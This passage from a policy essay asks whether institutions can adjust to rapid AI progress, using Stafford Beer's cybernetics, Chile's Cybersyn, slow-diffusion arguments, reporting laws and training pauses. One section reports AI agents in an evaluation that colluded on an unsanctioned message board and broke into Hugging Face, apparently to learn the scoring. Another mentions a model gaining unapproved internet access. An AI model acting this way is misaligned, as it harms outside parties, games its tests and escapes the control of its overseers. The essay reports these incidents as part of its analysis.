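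The comparison works better for a single institution with one job, such as METR. In January 2026 METR noted that its revised test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. By March, as Cotra explained, the suite was nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR released an update with much longer tasks in November, ten months after the January revision, while new models had been arriving every few months. By Beer's criterion METR is permanently unstable. It has still kept learning, and it knows the rate of change better than it knows how capable any one model is. Its difficulty is more like the moving equilibrium in the earlier models than the repeated blows in the cat example.

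### The argument from slow diffusion

The most serious objection to all of this is that institutions only have to adjust to what people do with AI, not to what it can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years, so the change would reach a drug regulator only at the speed of the trials.

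If they are right, the perturbation interval should be based on adoption rather than release dates, and it is much longer than 3.6 months. An appealing consequence of their argument is that organisations' slowness, which makes them poor at adjusting, also protects them and everyone downstream, because AI mostly reaches society through organisations.

Software is a good test because programmers took up AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happened when developers adopted successive generations of AI coding tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More apps appeared in the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

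The explanation is that somebody still has to review, combine and distribute the code. A Chinese summary of the study, Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), gives its estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this later human work as 0.25. The figure is low, meaning that extra code makes up for very little missing review. A standard production formula with that elasticity shows the effect. Let A be the AI-assisted work and H the human work that follows, both starting at 1 and equally important, so that output is

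Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising A by 180% while H stays the same raises output by 24%, and even unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are. This ceiling rises only when H grows, for instance because AI learns to do the reviewing too. The researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, involved more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This supports the case for slow diffusion, since less of the extra work shipped. It is also an example of what Beer described, because one group within the firm sped up and its output became a disturbance for the group next to it. A bottleneck like this protects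 the people beyond it from some of the extra work, but the reviewers still have to handle it.

One organisation's adoption of AI can force another to adjust. An app store has to check the additional apps even if nobody downloads them, and a court has to read additional filings even if they are worthless. When developers adopt AI quickly, a regulator that has to review their work has less time between shocks, however cautious it is about using AI itself.

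### Harms that need no adoption

The slow pace of institutional change doesn't delay an AI attack, because an attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce, redesign a hospital or win a regulator's approval. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face hadn't chosen to adopt these agents, and its own pace of organisational change didn't delay them.

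We can't infer from one break-in how often such shocks will come. Kapoor and colleagues don't deny the danger, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. But the case does show that the argument from slow diffusion applies only to harms that depend on an organisation choosing to adopt AI.

Responses to the attack also moved at different speeds, so there is no single settling time. METR's investigation came out within about a month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state could sue under existing law, which supports those who doubt that law always lags. But a court still has to decide the case, and until it does, other companies won't know what the law requires of them. How quickly engineers can find the intruders and shut them out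 matters most to a platform under attack.

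## Can institutions adjust faster, or AI change more slowly?

A platform under attack can't wait for a court, so it needs either faster help or fewer attacks. For the inspectorate with the exponentially growing workload, adjusting faster and slowing the growth by the same factor have the same effect on coverage, because only the product of the growth rate and the time constant τ matters. If its workload doubled every two years instead of every year, its coverage would rise from 42% to 59%, just as it did when τ was halved. The choice between them depends on the drawbacks of each and who is able to do it.

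### Beer's remedy

Beer thought managers already had a fast enough tool, the computer, but had not understood how to use it. He wanted to amplify the regulator's variety instead of adding more rules. Computers would read current data and discard whatever was normal, so people saw only the exceptions. The units closest to a problem would deal with it, and their superiors would step in only if those units failed.

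Beer got the chance to try this on a whole country in July 1971, when he received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, Chile's state development agency. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising firms faster than it could learn to run them. By the end of 1971 it had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other firms. It divided the managers' posts among its coalition parties, and workers in some plants refused to obey a manager from another party.

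Beer's project, called Cybersyn, had four parts, which Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes:

- Cybernet, a telex network linking the nationalised firms to Santiago
- Cyberstride, software that checked each firm's figures on the one mainframe available
- CHECO, a simulation of the Chilean economy
- an operations room, with seven chairs facing one another and screens on the walls

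Engineers visited the plants and chose about five figures to track in each, plus the share of workers absent, as a measure of unease. Each firm could send its data once a day. If a figure left its normal range, the warning was supposed to go only to the plant's manager, who had a fixed time to fix the problem. After that, the warning would go to the committee for the industry, and then higher. The engineers had to set this recovery time for each firm, so they were in effect estimating relaxation times. Officials would interfere with faults the plant was about to fix if the time was too short, and a serious fault could spread if it was too long.

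### What happened in Chile

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike that threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre beside the telex room, with eight sections for matters such as food and transport. Within 24 hours it was handling 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from the telexes which roads were open and where supplies were short. An energy official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 drivers striking. Beer quotes a minister as saying that the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without these tools.

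The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more sceptical in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022). He notes that the government used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room against the strike, that telegrams would have worked too, and that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet. He also finds no cybernetic principles in the response, which goes a little too far, because two of Beer's colleagues sorted the telexes into those that needed an immediate decision and those that officials could combine into a general picture. Without this sorting, which is a form of attenuation, the centre would probably have had more information than it could handle.

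The lasting gain was faster reporting. Chile's economic statistics had taken six months to compile. After the strike, CORFO sent the president a daily report based on figures a few days old. In the earlier model of delayed correction, an institution using six-month-old figures produces growing swings if its τ is below about 3.8 months. With five-day-old figures, τ can be as short as three or four days without causing growing swings.

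Better figures allow a faster correction, but someone still has to make it. *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from Medina's later book, describes how Flores came to doubt that the system could deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or the loss of foreign credit. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network showed which trucks were available but couldn't stop people from attacking them.

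Most of the rest never worked as planned. CHECO remained an experiment. The operations room was a prototype, designers drew its charts by hand, and Beer was still trying to get one of its screens to work in January 1973. Cyberstride ran, but Shalizi judges that its results came too late to give early warning.

The army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before anyone could compare how long firms took to recover with and without Cyberstride's warnings. Without that comparison, we can't use Chile to test Beer's theory. The strike shows only that a government can use a fast network well in an emergency.

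Beer's remedy was also slow to implement. He estimated that spreading his methods from a few model firms would take ten years, even if the number of firms grew exponentially. He proposed ten-day film-based courses, for sixty people at a time, to transform Chilean management within a year, but then ran into a shortage of 16mm film. Meanwhile, he complained that officials adopted the parts they liked, such as Cyberstride, and left the organisation of government unchanged.

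### Who controls the controller?

Whoever sets a plant's recovery time decides how free the plant is. Critics objected to this from the start. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) collects their charges and replies to them. In 1973, John Adams called Beer's model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that Cybersyn helped workers produce more without giving them any say in what the production was for. He thought this was closer to "managerial fascism" than to the democratic socialism it was meant to serve.

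Thomas answers with a distinction from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A person's freedom depends on how many obstacles stand in the way of a choice, how wide the range of choices is, and who set that range. Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chile's children under fifteen were malnourished, so higher production would have widened the choices of many people. Thomas says that Ulrich ignored this. He adds that Beer's model describes how systems survive and can't be blamed for the purposes people use it for. He also says that Chileans had elected Allende and could vote him out.

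The point about production is good, but the rest doesn't answer Ulrich. Voters who can remove a president every six years still have no say over how long a textile mill gets to fix its looms. Beer took the problem more seriously than his defender does. He wanted workers to help model their own plants, and in December 1972 he proposed that a worker chair the body at the head of nationalised industry.

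The practice was worse than the design. The head of the Chilean software team told Medina that his office sent its results straight to CORFO without notifying the plant managers. In Shalizi's account, which draws on Medina's book, the staff alerted the plant and the central offices at the same time. Either way, the plant lost the protected time that was supposed to make it autonomous, and this required no change to the software.

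### Work that survives interruption

Leaving work with units that can finish it alone also limits how much work an interruption can undo. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If the telephone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

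If each part added carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but nine in ten of his attempts succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000. His estimate counts only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although the successful ones take ten.

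Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If interruptions are ten times rarer, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If they never come, Tempus is faster, because Hora has extra joins to make. Dividing the work saves time when shocks are frequent, which is the situation Beer described.

Lawmakers who put everything about AI into one bill work like Tempus, as the EU found when ChatGPT arrived in the middle of its negotiations over the AI Act. They could instead pass separate laws on incident reporting, audits and liability, each of which would still stand if the next one stalled. But this helps only if the parts are stable. If each law depends on definitions in the others, changing one reopens them all, as in Beer's web.

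### Faster reports and faster corrections

American states have begun by requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. The act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

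Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three saves at most 12 days. If the correction is a new law that takes 32 months, as the EU needed after ChatGPT, the saving is about 1% of the total. If it is a software fix that takes two weeks, the total falls from 29 days to 17. The shorter deadline therefore helps most where somebody already has the power and the means to act. The deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident, so it doesn't help with faults that nobody has noticed.

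These laws nearly reverse Beer's arrangement. His design gave a firm time to solve a problem before anyone higher up heard of it, whereas an AI developer must report by the deadline even if it has already fixed the fault. This is reasonable when the harm can reach people outside the firm within hours. But it sends the regulator more reports, so the regulator needs people who can pick out the urgent ones, just as Flores's emergency centre needed them in October 1972. If a legislature adds a reporting duty without adding such people, the result is mostly a longer queue of reports.

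### Smaller shocks

A developer can also split a large shock into smaller ones. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

The model of fixed-size shocks shows why this can work. Splitting its yearly shock into four equal ones, three months apart, lowers the peak from 1.58J to 1.13J without changing the average displacement. The split would still look worse by Beer's criterion, because it shortens the interval between shocks from twelve months to three.

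Staging can backfire if each stage forces the regulator into another disruptive reorganisation, so the stages should differ in scale or in who has access, while the rules stay the same. Developers also can't stop halfway once they publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

Resilience reduces the damage an event does. It includes backups, spare capacity and staff who can work by hand when the computers fail. Beer noticed during the strike that Chile's inefficient distribution system had far more vehicles than it normally needed. This slack helped the government get by with the few it still controlled, whereas an efficient system with no idle trucks might have run short of supplies sooner.

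Work to make systems more resilient also perturbs them. In November 2026 a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that no evidence linked them. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

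### Fewer shocks

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

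The second pause ended with new safeguards in place, so OpenAI's staff had some chance to settle before the next shock. It did little for anyone outside the company, because eleven days is only a tenth of the time METR's time horizon takes to double, and progress can continue at the old rate afterwards.

Even a long pause has only a temporary effect. If growth in the inspectorate's workload stops for a year, its coverage rises from 42% to about 65%, but a year after growth resumes it is back to 49%. If companies keep improving their models in private during the pause and release everything at the end, the workload doubles at once and coverage falls to 32%, lower than if there had been no pause. The inspectorate could avoid this by preparing for the models it knew were coming, so a pause in releases helps much more if regulators can see what companies are holding back.

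A lasting slowdown needs a measurable quantity to limit. Governments can count the computing power used in training, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit set at that level would not have applied to them, including some that advanced the frontier.

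*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, the combined gain is 24-fold a year. Freezing compute would leave the sixfold gain from algorithms, slowing the pace by a little less than half on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown could be greater, since researchers need computers to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

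The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban targets acceleration, which keeps coverage falling without end in the inspectorate model. But companies already use AI throughout their research, so a legislator would have to specify how much AI help to allow.

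### Objections to slowing down

A company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. If four companies each release an important model every four months, evenly spaced, one appears each month. If one company stops, the average interval rises only to about 40 days. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. If every American company paused, others would therefore reach the present frontier in roughly three months, which is plenty of time to fix a security flaw but not to pass a law. It would take them longer if they depend on copying the leaders.

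If the companies slow down together, they may break competition law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since rivals who agree to hold back better products harm their customers whatever their motives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

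Slowing down also delays benefits, and for a patient waiting for a treatment, a delay can be as bad as a refusal. Slow diffusion partly answers this objection. If frontier models arrived a few months later, hospitals and other slow adopters would lose little at first, but the delay would postpone attacks by almost as long. This favours short pauses, though less so if defenders would have used the new model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

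A frightened legislature acting in haste can also easily write a definition that covers too much, then take years to repair it. Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the proposed ban would criminalise AI that people already use. An expiry date would limit the damage but require another round of lawmaking when the law expired.

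### Dynamism and stability

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what a society needs in order to adapt. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the writer Virginia Postrel defended "dynamism", an open process in which people experiment, compete and correct one another, against "stasis", a future that somebody plans and controls. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has applied this distinction to AI safety and worries that many proposals lean towards stasis, with a few approved companies under close supervision. Beer's ideas give her some support, since thousands of people trying different responses have more variety than one ministry.

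David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, replies that dynamism depends on stability. Postrel's own system needs commitments that people can understand, enforce and expect to last. In game theory, players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate if the rules stay the same for long enough. If the payoffs keep changing, they can't tell whether they are still playing the same game. This is close to Beer's argument about learning, though Manheim draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) instead.

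Manheim would let people build houses, power stations and transport much faster, because this kind of progress is familiar and others can adjust to it. He would reserve extreme caution for a few technologies, such as advanced AI and bioengineering, that could change many things at once. He thinks building AI smarter than people should require broad consent, rather than being left to the developers most willing to take risks.

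It is hard to know in advance which technologies belong on the short list. Manheim's example of a surprise is the car, which looked like a faster horse but changed courtship by letting young couples get away from their neighbours. A regulator in 1900 would have put it with the houses and power stations. AI is easier to classify, since its developers say openly that they mean it to do almost any kind of mental work. But someone still has to obtain the broad consent that Manheim wants, and the legislatures that could do so are among the slow institutions that Beer complained about.
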